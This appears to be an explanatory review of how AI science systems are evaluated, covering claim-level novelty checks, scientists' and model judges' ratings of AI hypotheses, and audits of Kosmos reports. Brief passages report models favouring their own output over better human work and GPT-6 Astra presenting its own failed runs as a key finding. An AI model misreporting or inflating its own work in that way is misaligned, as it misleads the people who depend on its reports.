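The claim's novelty is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. ClaimNov scores a whole proposal by averaging the novelty of its claims, with weights of 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.

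One earlier publication is enough to make a claim old, but the formula can rate such a claim as newer than one that no paper fully covers. If one paper fully covers a claim and the other nine are unrelated, the coverage is 1 / 1.998 = 0.50, which is slightly lower than the coverage of the VAV1 claim in the example, although no paper fully covers that claim. The damage is limited because the final judge's prompt includes the individual grades but not the combined score. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried setting a pass mark for the combined score, but found none that worked well.

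With the list of graded claims, the judge rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. The same model rejected 11.8% when it read the eight nearest abstracts instead. A version that rejected a proposal whenever an earlier paper had established any central claim caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 56.8% of the later-published ideas. That rule is too strict because most good research builds on something known. A check needs evidence about each claim, but it should judge the proposal as a whole.

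### How far to trust the error rates

ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is probably not meaningful. CoI-Agent wrongly rejected 15 of the 400 later-published ideas and ClaimNov rejected 6, but 14 of the 15 came from a single starting paper, as did 4 of the 6. After accounting for this clustering, the two checks were statistically indistinguishable. ClaimNov's final judgment costs about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's check (1.0 cents against 3.9), but that figure excludes ClaimNov's earlier steps. When a pilot with 40 ideas counted the full cost, ClaimNov was more expensive, at 8.7 cents per accepted idea against 4.7.

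A more serious concern is that many of the "new" ideas may not have been new. People compared 45 of the later-published ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers and confirmed only 28 as novel. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimates that about 60% of the 400 were novel. If so, a perfect check would have rejected about 160 of them, and ClaimNov's 1.5% rejection rate would partly reflect leniency. The estimate is rough because only one person judged each idea, and GPT-5 confirmed a larger share (305 of the 400).

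The results on the 45 ideas support this concern:

| Check | Rejected, of 28 confirmed as novel | Rejected, of 17 judged already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 11 | 11 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

The sample deliberately included some ideas that a cautious check had rejected, so these numbers aren't fair estimates of the overall rates. Even so, the two checks that scored best in the main audit let through nearly all the already published ideas.

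Deliberate copies may therefore be a poor substitute for the repeats that a generator produces by accident. Opus 4.6 matched 837 of the 3,000 generated proposals to an earlier paper that seemed to contain the same idea. The team tested ClaimNov on 407 of these proposals, and it rejected only 18%. People checked 15 of the matches and agreed with nine. A version of ClaimNov with a slightly narrower search rejected one of those nine. The judge that read abstracts without the graded claims rejected seven of them, but also rejected three of the six proposals that people considered new.

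If nine in 15 is typical, about 500 of the 3,000 proposals were already published. ClaimNov rejected 2.9% of the 3,000, or about 87, so it would have missed more than 400 published ideas even if every rejection was correct. Fifteen proposals are too few for a precise estimate, but ClaimNov's 97% success rate on copies clearly doesn't apply to ordinary generated ideas.

The fixed pools also make the task easier than a real search. With pools of about 200 papers instead of 20, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools but also rejected eight when the source was missing, compared with one for ClaimNov. A search of the whole literature covers millions of papers, and Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that it would often miss the source.

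Sonnet 4.6 wrote the copies and the new ideas and also judged them, so it may have found its own writing easier to assess. The team reran ClaimNov's last step with two other judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 287 of 347 copies and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caught 304, so the method works without Sonnet, but less well. With gpt-oss-120b, the graded claims reduced both false alarms and copies caught, and the balance between the two was slightly worse than with abstracts alone.

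### Naming the right earlier paper

A scientist told that an idea is "not new" will want to see the earlier paper. ClaimNov named the right source for 366 of the 367 copies it caught, but its top-ranked paper matched the one named by the reviewer for only 21% of the disputed proposals. Choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to that of the whole proposal matched the reviewer's paper 37% of the time.

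Part of the problem is that ClaimNov can't match a claim it didn't extract. For the 39 disputes about a resource such as a dataset, it extracted a resource claim from only 12 of the proposals. The labels are also unreliable. A language model identified the disputes in the reviews, and when people checked 100 of them, they considered 59 genuine and found that 67 were linked to the correct earlier paper. Even a perfect system would therefore have disagreed with many of the labels.

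The existing checks identify a paper only when they reject the proposal. Si and colleagues' check identified the reviewer's paper for 47% of the disputed proposals, but it rejected about 80% of them, including 81% of those the conference had accepted. ClaimNov rejected 3% of the accepted proposals. By combining ClaimNov's verdict with the embedding ranking, the team could accept the proposal and identify the right paper in 36% of cases.

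### When the hypothesis comes from a dataset

All four test sets contain AI research proposals, which usually describe a problem, a method and several contributions. A hypothesis from a dataset is often a single result, so judging its claims is nearly the same task as judging the whole proposal. The difficulty is then in deciding how closely a published result must match each part of the claim. For example, a published result about VAV1 in the spleen may or may not mean that a broader claim about immune tissue is already known.

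*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a check better suited to this. It splits a biological hypothesis into the intervention, target, measured outcome and organism, then searches with combinations of synonyms for the intervention and target. This should help with genes and diseases that have several names. ClaimNov's grading instructions also include the useful rule that a measurement from a different population doesn't by itself cover a new measurement.

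A novelty check is more informative if it reports how much of a hypothesis is already published, and in which papers, than if it only labels the hypothesis "new" or "not new". For example, earlier studies had partly anticipated AutoDiscovery's hypothesis about lobular breast tumours, so "partly covered", with a list of those studies, would describe it better than either label.

The timing of the check also matters. Denario starts from a description of a dataset and can search the literature before it runs the analysis. With no result yet to compare, the search can at best show that nobody has asked the question. The check can also count a standard method applied to new data as novel, which is reasonable in some fields but lenient for a system that mainly applies standard methods to data. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues leave the final decision to a person. The agents in *Hypothesis Hunting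 with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) write up their findings first, and an automated review can then reject a report for overlapping with established work.

Even a well-timed search may miss a published result if it doesn't cover supplementary files. Large studies often produce thousands of results and discuss only a few in the text, leaving the rest in supplementary tables. Pasche, Mottaz and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the use of supplementary materials to improve genomic variant discovery*, searched for 1,803 genetic variants, which are differences in DNA between people. They found no match for 907 of them in abstracts or full texts, but 571 of those 907 (63%) had at least one match in a supplementary file. Major literature search engines, including PubMed and Europe PMC, did not index these files at the time.

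Only about two thirds of the matched documents that Pasche and colleagues checked by hand were correct. Even a correct match doesn't always mean that someone has published the hypothesis, because many of the files contained only a computer prediction or the frequency of a variant in a population. But about a sixth of the documents they checked came from studies that test variants across the whole genome for links with a trait. If a table in one of these documents contains the association that an agent has just found, the result is already public, even if nobody has described it in a sentence, and a check of only titles and abstracts would miss it.

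Other results are not public. *Kosmos* (2025) reports that two runs of the AI system Kosmos reproduced discoveries that were either unpublished or too recent for its language models to have learned about. No literature search could have identified the unpublished ones as known. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, so a hypothesis may look new when several groups have already tested it and found nothing. In other cases the literature is available but people disagree about what it already contains, as happened with a hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist.

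Finding no match is therefore better evidence of novelty when the search finds a larger share of published results. Suppose 30 of 100 hypotheses are already published, the search finds 60% of those, and the check never rejects a new one. The check accepts 82 hypotheses, of which 12 (15%) are already published. If half of the published results are only in supplementary files that the search can't read, it finds 30%, and 21 of the 91 accepted hypotheses (23%) are already published. Developers could estimate the share found in their own field by taking known results from supplementary tables, rewording them as hypotheses and counting how many the check flags as published.

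## Ratings by scientists and by model judges

After a novelty check, a list of hypotheses is usually still too long to test in full, so many developers use ratings from scientists or model judges to decide which ones to test first. Most of the evidence on how good these ratings are comes from hypotheses and research ideas that language models generated from papers or a topic, not from datasets.

### Asking authors about their own research questions

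Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest survey so far, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal review) to judge AI-generated hypotheses about their own research questions. Of the preprints, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry.

OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from each paper. The team discarded any background that nearly revealed those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author received five of these, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated their novelty, feasibility and probability of being true from 1 to 9. The authors also rated how willing they were to pursue each one. Of the 6,749 scientists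 who took part, 5,259 remained after the team removed careless responses, with 25,139 sets of ratings.

The participants had written papers about the puzzles, so few people knew the puzzles better. But they had already finished their studies, so they may already have known part of the answer, and they knew that the hypotheses came from AI. There was also only about one participant for every 18 preprints. Participants resembled non-participants in age, citations, publications and earlier work with AI, but may still have differed in their attitudes to AI.

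### What scientists were willing to pursue

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that they considered likely to be true. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Ranking hypotheses by willingness would therefore tend to put surprising ones low on the list, even though AutoDiscovery searches for them.

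Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity to the author's hypotheses was associated with about 0.13 more points of willingness, roughly the same as a one-point increase in the novelty rating. This is in addition to any effect of similarity on the other ratings. Authors rated similar hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and probable.

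This could be partly vanity and partly knowledge. If an author's own hypothesis had just held up in an experiment, a similar one was more likely to be true. The survey can't separate these explanations because Bao and colleagues didn't test the hypotheses.

Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the hypotheses, though they rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability much as others did. Willingness differed by only about 0.16 points between the least and most cited people in a field.

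### Few predictions of no effect

Bao and colleagues also counted how often models predicted that an expected effect would be absent, for example that a drug has no effect on a symptom it is expected to relieve. They call such a prediction a substantive null hypothesis, because the absence is predicted and not just the starting assumption of a test.

Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, but every model made this prediction far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. Some authors may have had preliminary results pointing to no effect that the models couldn't see. Giving the models the paper's full introduction or access to web search didn't close the gap, although neither would reveal unpublished results.

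When a system tests a dataset and finds no effect, that result alone is weak evidence that the effect is absent, as AutoDiscovery's small Alzheimer's analysis showed. To support a prediction of no effect, an agent needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is reliably smaller than a chosen limit. Developers who want findings of no effect will probably have to ask for them explicitly.

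### How closely model judges agree with scientists

The team gave three model judges the same instructions and scales as the scientists. The best was OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a similar result for a specialized novelty scorer, which had a correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, almost the same as the 0.385 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

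The model judges in Bao and colleagues' survey rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ones harshly. Prompting the models to use extreme scores barely helped. Because many hypotheses get almost the same score, the models' ratings are a poor way to sort a long list.

Asking a judge to compare two hypotheses directly works better. The team tested this on 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than the other. They also trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a score for each hypothesis, on other scientists' ratings. It learns from pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula:

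P(scientist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the model predicts a 69% chance that the scientist prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' choices and pushes them further apart when the ratings differ by more. The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher:

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
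| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the pair directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| New reward model for all fields, tested on biology | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| New reward model for biology, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

The judge often gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating, and a tie doesn't show which one it preferred. Scores below 50% therefore don't mean that the judge preferred the opposite hypotheses to the scientists.

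Bao and colleagues report that their reward models improve on the strongest alternatives by up to 27%, or 14 percentage points on average. That comparison leaves out judges that compare pairs directly. The biology model leads the best of those judges by only 3 to 8 points, and the model for all fields is slightly worse than that judge on feasibility in biology. These leads are approximate because the judge's figures cover all four fields. However, the preferences of the judges that compare pairs changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

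The model judges in this survey date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with scientists more closely, though progress may be uneven. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

### When models judge their own work

Two of the model judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses, and both gave the AI-generated ones higher novelty ratings. The average ratings were 7.30 against 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This could be a bias towards AI writing, but the survey can't confirm that because the scientists didn't rate the human hypotheses. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, human experts who didn't know where the ideas came from also rated the AI-generated ones as more novel.

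To show that a model unfairly prefers its own work, researchers need separate evidence that the alternative is better. The research group Epoch AI had such evidence when it tested six recent models in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch's work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better human work.

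*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of these tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own research. The model set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If the same model had graded the report, it might well have repeated the mistake.

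Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. Developers can have a different company's model judge the output, but models trained on similar text may still share some preferences.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

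A rating given before an experiment is a prediction, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such predictions by having people carry out the ideas. They took 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from the 2024 rating study and all about language-model research. They randomly assigned these to 43 researchers, who chose only the topic. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. A separate group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing who or what had proposed the ideas. The average scores, out of 10, were:

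| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas went from scoring higher on every measure to scoring lower, though with only 43 projects the final differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the early ratings overvalued the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

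Individual ideas' scores before and after the experiments were mostly weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting before the experiments tended to be rated lower than the others afterwards.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas may explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. Researchers with an AI idea spent an average of 94 hours on it, compared with 113 hours for a human idea. However, reviewers rated the quality of the code equally and found both groups almost equally faithful to the original ideas.

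### Comparing ratings with later papers

Carrying out ideas is expensive, so Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, checked whether generated ideas resembled papers that researchers published later. Meta's Llama 3.3 proposed 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it could draw on papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and counted a match if the embedding similarity was at least 0.96. An idea's score was the highest value among its matching papers of:

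0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

Ideas without a match scored zero. Ideas based on earlier papers had a match in 81% of cases, compared with 42% for the others, and their average score was 2.5 times as high (0.297 against 0.119). A model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same ratings for overall quality, with averages of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

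Among the ideas based on papers, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the method would produce a negative correlation even with a perfect judge of novelty, because it scores ideas by their resemblance to what other people went on to do. An original idea scores zero if nobody pursued it within 30 months.

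The score also depends mostly on whether an idea resembles a conference paper. An uncited paper at a leading conference scores 0.4. To score the same, a paper published elsewhere needs about two thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the collection. The median score for the ideas based on papers was 0.403, so citations hardly affected the score of a typical idea.

The matching is also crude, because nearly all texts on AI had a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98 with this embedding model. The advantage of reading papers grew from 1.1 times at a threshold of 0.93 to 3.8 times at 0.965. Ideas that a model bases on papers may match better simply because they read more like abstracts. Llama's training data also extended to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so the data may have included some of the later papers. This applies to both sets of ideas,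 so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them.

For hypotheses generated from datasets, developers could compare ratings with outcomes more cleanly by rating the hypotheses first and then testing all of them on data collected later. The outcome would be whether each hypothesis held up, rather than whether it resembled a popular paper.

### Experts disagree with each other too

One defense of model judges is that scientists are not a reliable standard either. In the 2024 rating study, novelty scores varied more between reviewers than between ideas. Bao and colleagues compared reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

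For normally distributed ratings, a correlation of r corresponds to agreement on this share of pairs:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The best model judge's correlation of 0.35 therefore corresponds to about 61% agreement with a scientist, the same as between two conference reviewers.

However, the comparison favors the judge because the conference figure combines scores from different people for each paper, so a harsh reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the other can reverse their order. Two people who had both read the same two papers would probably agree more often. The same problem affects Bao and colleagues' claim that their reward models exceed agreement between reviewers, since each pair in their test came from a single scientist.

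Averaging also reduces the effect of disagreement between experts. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.34, the average scores of two separate groups of five have a correlation of about 0.72. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share, such as a preference for familiar ideas, and it doesn't help much if they all rely on the same AI-written summary. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial with 50 professional analysts in which the researchers randomly chose which option an AI agent would favor. The analysts picked that option 86% of the time.

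### Using ratings to order a queue

Even weak ratings can help a team choose which hypotheses to test first. Suppose a team has 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and can test only 20. If it picks them at random, it should find four true ones on average. If its ratings rank a true hypothesis above a false one 65% of the time, testing the 20 with the highest ratings should find about seven, assuming that the ratings of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width.

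This is a large gain for very little money, but about 13 of the top 20 hypotheses are false, and 13 of the 20 true ones rank lower. A high rating raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 20% to about 34%, which justifies testing it but not accepting it as true. The 65% accuracy is also an assumption. The reward models predict scientists' judgments with roughly that accuracy, but nobody has measured how well they predict which hypotheses are true.

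Ratings are probably least accurate for new hypotheses. A scientist or a model can easily rate "VAV1 regulates IL2 production" as probable because the literature supports it. Without such literature, they have to judge by how plausible the claim sounds, which the execution study suggests can be misleading.

A team that tests only its top-rated hypotheses won't learn how many of the others are true. It can estimate that number by reserving some tests for hypotheses chosen at random from the rest of the list.

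## Kosmos: scientists check a system's reports statement by statement

A rating gives one score to a whole hypothesis, but the report behind it may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the research organization FutureHouse, had scientists check statements one at a time in reports from Kosmos, an AI system the company released in November 2025.

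A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why one kind of neuron is especially vulnerable to aging. The system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, starting up to ten tasks in parallel in each cycle. Some tasks go to agents that write and run analysis code, and the others go to agents that find and read papers. In an average run, the agents complete 166 analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, writing about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers.

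That is far more text than a language model can take in at once. Kosmos therefore keeps a "world model", a structured store of summaries that it updates after each cycle and uses to choose the next tasks. This lets an analysis agent follow up on something a literature agent found hours earlier. At the end, the system writes three or four accounts of its main findings, each with about 25 claims.

### What the links make checkable

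Every statement in these reports links to a paper or to a notebook, a file that holds the analysis code and its output. A reader can open the notebook to see whether a number came from the data, which columns the agent used and which rows it dropped. The reader can check a claim from the literature against the cited paper.

Records like these can make flaws much easier to find. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, had a model judge check the work of two other research systems for problems such as undisclosed changes to the data or choosing results by their test scores. Half of the examples were flawed, some of them deliberately. The judge was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, little better than chance. With the full logs and code, it was right 81.5% of the time.

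But a link shows only where a statement came from. The code may correctly compare two groups that differ in some other important way. Kosmos can also cite a paper accurately but draw an unsound conclusion from it. In one run, it proposed that a genetic variant affects the protein SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. Published work shows that this RNA binds to the same region, but the variant doesn't overlap any of the predicted binding sites.

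The links also leave out most of the run. Each account draws on eight or nine tasks, so four accounts cite at most 36 of the 202 tasks in an average run, or less than a fifth. The uncited tasks may include analyses that contradict the accounts. The *Kosmos* paper describes no correction for the number of analyses across a run.

### The audit of 102 statements

To measure accuracy, Edison took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative. Expert scientists marked each one as supported or refuted, using a different method for each type of statement:

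- For a data analysis, they received the dataset and tried to reproduce the result with their own code.
- For a claim from the literature, they searched for papers that supported or contradicted it.
- For an interpretation, they read a summary of the relevant results and judged whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference.

The evaluators read the report for context, but Edison didn't show them the original code or sources. This makes their agreement more informative, because someone who follows the agent's code may repeat its mistakes. It also means the audit didn't test how much the links help a reader.

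Evaluators could answer "unsure" at first. If the statement was unclear or incomplete, Edison clarified it or added information and asked for a definite answer. The results therefore apply partly to statements that were clearer than the ones in the reports, and Edison doesn't say how many it changed. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
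| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Interpretations were probably less accurate than data analyses, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only 19 interpretations. These intervals are too narrow, because all the statements came from three reports and a fourth might have been much better or worse.

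Edison published several of the evaluators' verdicts. In one refuted analysis, the agent had reported a very strong correlation between two kinds of molecule in mouse brains. The evaluator found only a weak one (p ≈ 0.3) and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

An analysis rated as supported can still mislead. According to the report, the correlation between two other molecules "lost significance" after adjusting for a third, falling from 0.910 to 0.744 (p = 0.149). The evaluator got exactly the same numbers, so the statement is accurate. But the group contained only six mice, too few for even a correlation of 0.744 to be significant, and a reader could easily conclude that the relationship had disappeared.

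One refuted interpretation was that brain cells adapt their membranes to the cold. The report based this on the share of polyunsaturated fats in cell membranes, which was 31.0% in cold mice and 30.0% in warm ones. Untreated mice had 30.6% and didn't differ reliably from either group, so the evaluator considered the difference too small and uncertain to support the conclusion. Edison thinks Kosmos often does badly on interpretations because it mistakes statistical significance for scientific value.

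### How errors add up

The figure of 57.9% is probably too high for a reader who wants to know whether an interpretation is sound. Edison told evaluators to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct, but about one data analysis in seven was not. If an interpretation depends on a single analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is

0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495

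or about one in two.

Errors also accumulate over a whole account. If each statement has a 79.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten are all right is

0.794¹⁰ = 0.10

For an account with 25 claims it is about 0.3%, and a reader should expect about five of the 25 to be wrong.

Errors tend to occur together. If an agent mixes up some of the mice, every statement based on that analysis may be wrong, and the world model can pass the mistake on to later tasks. As a result, more accounts will be free of errors than calculated, but the rest will have more errors each. Some errors also matter much less than others. A wrong detail about one molecule may leave the main finding intact, but a wrong interpretation often makes the main finding itself wrong.

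### Rediscovering results that nobody had published

Checking statements doesn't show whether a system found the most important result in the data. Edison tested this by giving Kosmos datasets that scientists had already analyzed. If the scientists' result is unpublished, the system can't look it up or reproduce it from its training data.

One dataset came from research on why cooling protects the brain from injury. Scientists had activated neurons that lower body temperature in mice, then measured small molecules in the brains of 17 animals. Six had cooled down, five had received the same treatment but stayed warm in heated housing, and six were controls. The scientists posted their paper only after Kosmos had analyzed the data.

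Both analyses found that cooling had the strongest effect on the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Several raw materials had become scarcer and several finished products more common, which suggests that cells were recycling old nucleotides. Recycling takes less energy than making them from scratch. Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen molecules were also on the scientists' list, and the sizes of the changes agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998).

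The R² mainly shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly, since both sides compared the same mice. The overlap of nine out of fifteen is more informative because it depends on how each side chose and ranked the molecules.

Kosmos also concluded that recycling was the most likely explanation, whereas the scientists wrote only that it "could support energy conservation". Kosmos ruled out extra production because it found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the materials that cells use to make them from scratch. The data can't rule this out, as Edison acknowledges. They record how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and a material can stay at the same level while cells make and use much more of it. The recycling explanation relies on the same measurements, so it is uncertain too.

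It is hard to know how often Kosmos would succeed at such a test. Preliminary runs on this dataset and two others gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data, and Edison doesn't report how many runs there were. A match on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence than one match in ten attempts. Kosmos could also rediscover a known result in a run whose other findings are all false.

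Two of the other tests were similar. In one, Kosmos reproduced a finding about humidity in the manufacture of solar cells. The other concerned the wiring of neurons in five species, and the original paper was already online. Edison found no sign that Kosmos had read or memorized it, and a second run with models trained before its publication reached the same main conclusions. The details matched less well, as Kosmos's estimates of how many partners each neuron connects to had a correlation of only 0.46 with the published ones, even after the researchers excluded nonsensical estimates for two of the eight datasets.

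### A new claim about aging neurons

Edison's main example of a new discovery concerns the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain where Alzheimer's disease damages neurons early. Kosmos analyzed gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and found that the gene Atp10a became less active with age in these neurons. Atp10a encodes a flippase, a protein that moves certain fats from the outer to the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined as well.

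When a cell has fewer flippases, a fat called phosphatidylserine may stay on its outside, where it signals microglia, the brain's immune cells, to engulf the cell. Genes that microglia use for this were more active in old mice. Kosmos therefore proposed that microglia remove entorhinal neurons because the neurons lose their flippases.

Edison checked the claim by giving it to its data-analysis agent and asking the agent to test it five times on each of three datasets:

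| Dataset | Analyses that supported the claim |
| --- | --- |
| The original mouse data | 5 of 5 |
| Mouse data from another research group | 5 of 5, with smaller effects |
| Human brains at different stages of Alzheimer's disease | 4 of 5 |

The second and third datasets are useful evidence that the gene activity changes outside the original sample. In the human data, flippase activity was also lower in entorhinal neurons at the stage when the disease reaches that region, but not in a region that it affects later. The number of supporting analyses adds little evidence, because the five runs on each dataset aren't independent. The agent's input also showed which answer Edison hoped to confirm. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random sets of genes, which could have shown whether flippases decline more than other genes in these neurons.

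All three datasets measure gene activity. None shows phosphatidylserine on the outside of the neurons, or microglia engulfing the neurons, so the proposed cause remains untested. When Edison announced *Kosmos* in November 2025, it said laboratory work on this claim was under way. More than a year later, neither a laboratory result nor the planned paper on the mouse data seems to have appeared.

### Months of work and the time needed to check it

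Edison estimates that an average run does 4.1 months of expert work. It allows 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for an analysis and 174 working hours in a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 4.1

This estimate is the time a person would need to repeat everything the system did. More than half of that time is for reading papers, but few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. By this measure, a system could become more "productive" by reading more irrelevant papers.

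Seven scientists who had supplied objectives for Kosmos gave a second estimate. They thought the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average, with a 95% interval from about 3.8 to 8.4. They were asked for calendar time and, separately, how many people would work on the project, so their answers don't necessarily mean six months of full-time work. Edison calls such estimates "intrinsically suspect". It adds that the original research behind each of the three rediscoveries took about four months, although it doesn't know how much of that time the researchers spent on these findings.

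Longer runs seem to give diminishing returns. The estimated time saved only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, and Edison has found that Kosmos is more likely to pursue chance correlations in longer runs.

None of these estimates subtracts the time needed to check the results. Three or four accounts with 25 claims each contain 75 to 100 claims. Suppose a scientist repeats the audit on all of them, spending two hours on each data analysis and 15 minutes on every other claim. If the mix of statements is the same as in the audit, this would take about 90 to 120 hours, or half to two thirds of a working month. A scientist who reads the original notebooks instead of writing new code could finish sooner but might miss more errors.

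If a run really replaced four months of work, it would save most of that time even after a full check. The saving is much smaller if the scientist would never have done most of the work, or if the main finding turns out to be wrong. A run cost $200 at launch, so the scientist's time makes up nearly all the cost of a verified report. A sensible order is to check the main interpretation first, then the few analyses it depends on.

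### Independent tests and the newer version

Other researchers have found problems that checking statements one by one could easily miss. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked Kosmos to find predictors of which patients with inflammatory diseases won't respond to treatment. After about eight hours and 111 tasks, it produced a convincing report in which it claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed two important datasets, and it had tested its predictions on a supposedly independent dataset that was nearly identical to another it used. That made the test worthless, even if every number in the report was reproducible and had a working link.

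The team then gave Kosmos a dataset they had prepared by hand. It identified many of the same genes as the researchers, but its predictions for groups of patients it hadn't trained on were barely better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.51. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient from one class above a random patient from the other, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers' own models reached 0.61 to 0.63. But their four groups of patients included the same two nearly identical datasets, so their scores may also be too high unless they removed the overlap.

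*When AI Does Science* compared three Kosmos hypotheses with random sets of genes and counted one success, one uncertain result and one failure, but the results are more mixed than that count suggests. The failed hypothesis, that the activity of DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation, was tested on only four cell lines. Even a perfect match between two rankings of four items has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so this dataset could not have produced a significant result.

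The success was the gene CDO1, whose activity had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well. However, Kosmos picked the gene after seeing the data, and about 78 genes in a table of 20,000 would do as well, so a system could find one by searching the table. The test also used the same cell lines as Kosmos instead of new data. The same hypothesis included a second gene, and 34% of random genes did at least as well as that one.

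All 102 statements came from a version of Kosmos that Edison has since replaced. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls that version "Legacy Kosmos" and describes a successor that talks to users during the research and accepts corrections. Scientists can now object before the final report, which may prevent some of the long detours. White and colleagues describe the hypotheses as expert-level but give no new accuracy figure. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page, updated in October 2026, lists tests of how well models perform predefined biology tasks, but these don't measure how many statements in a report are true.

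## Confirmation in the laboratory: Robin, co-scientist and Anthropic's agents

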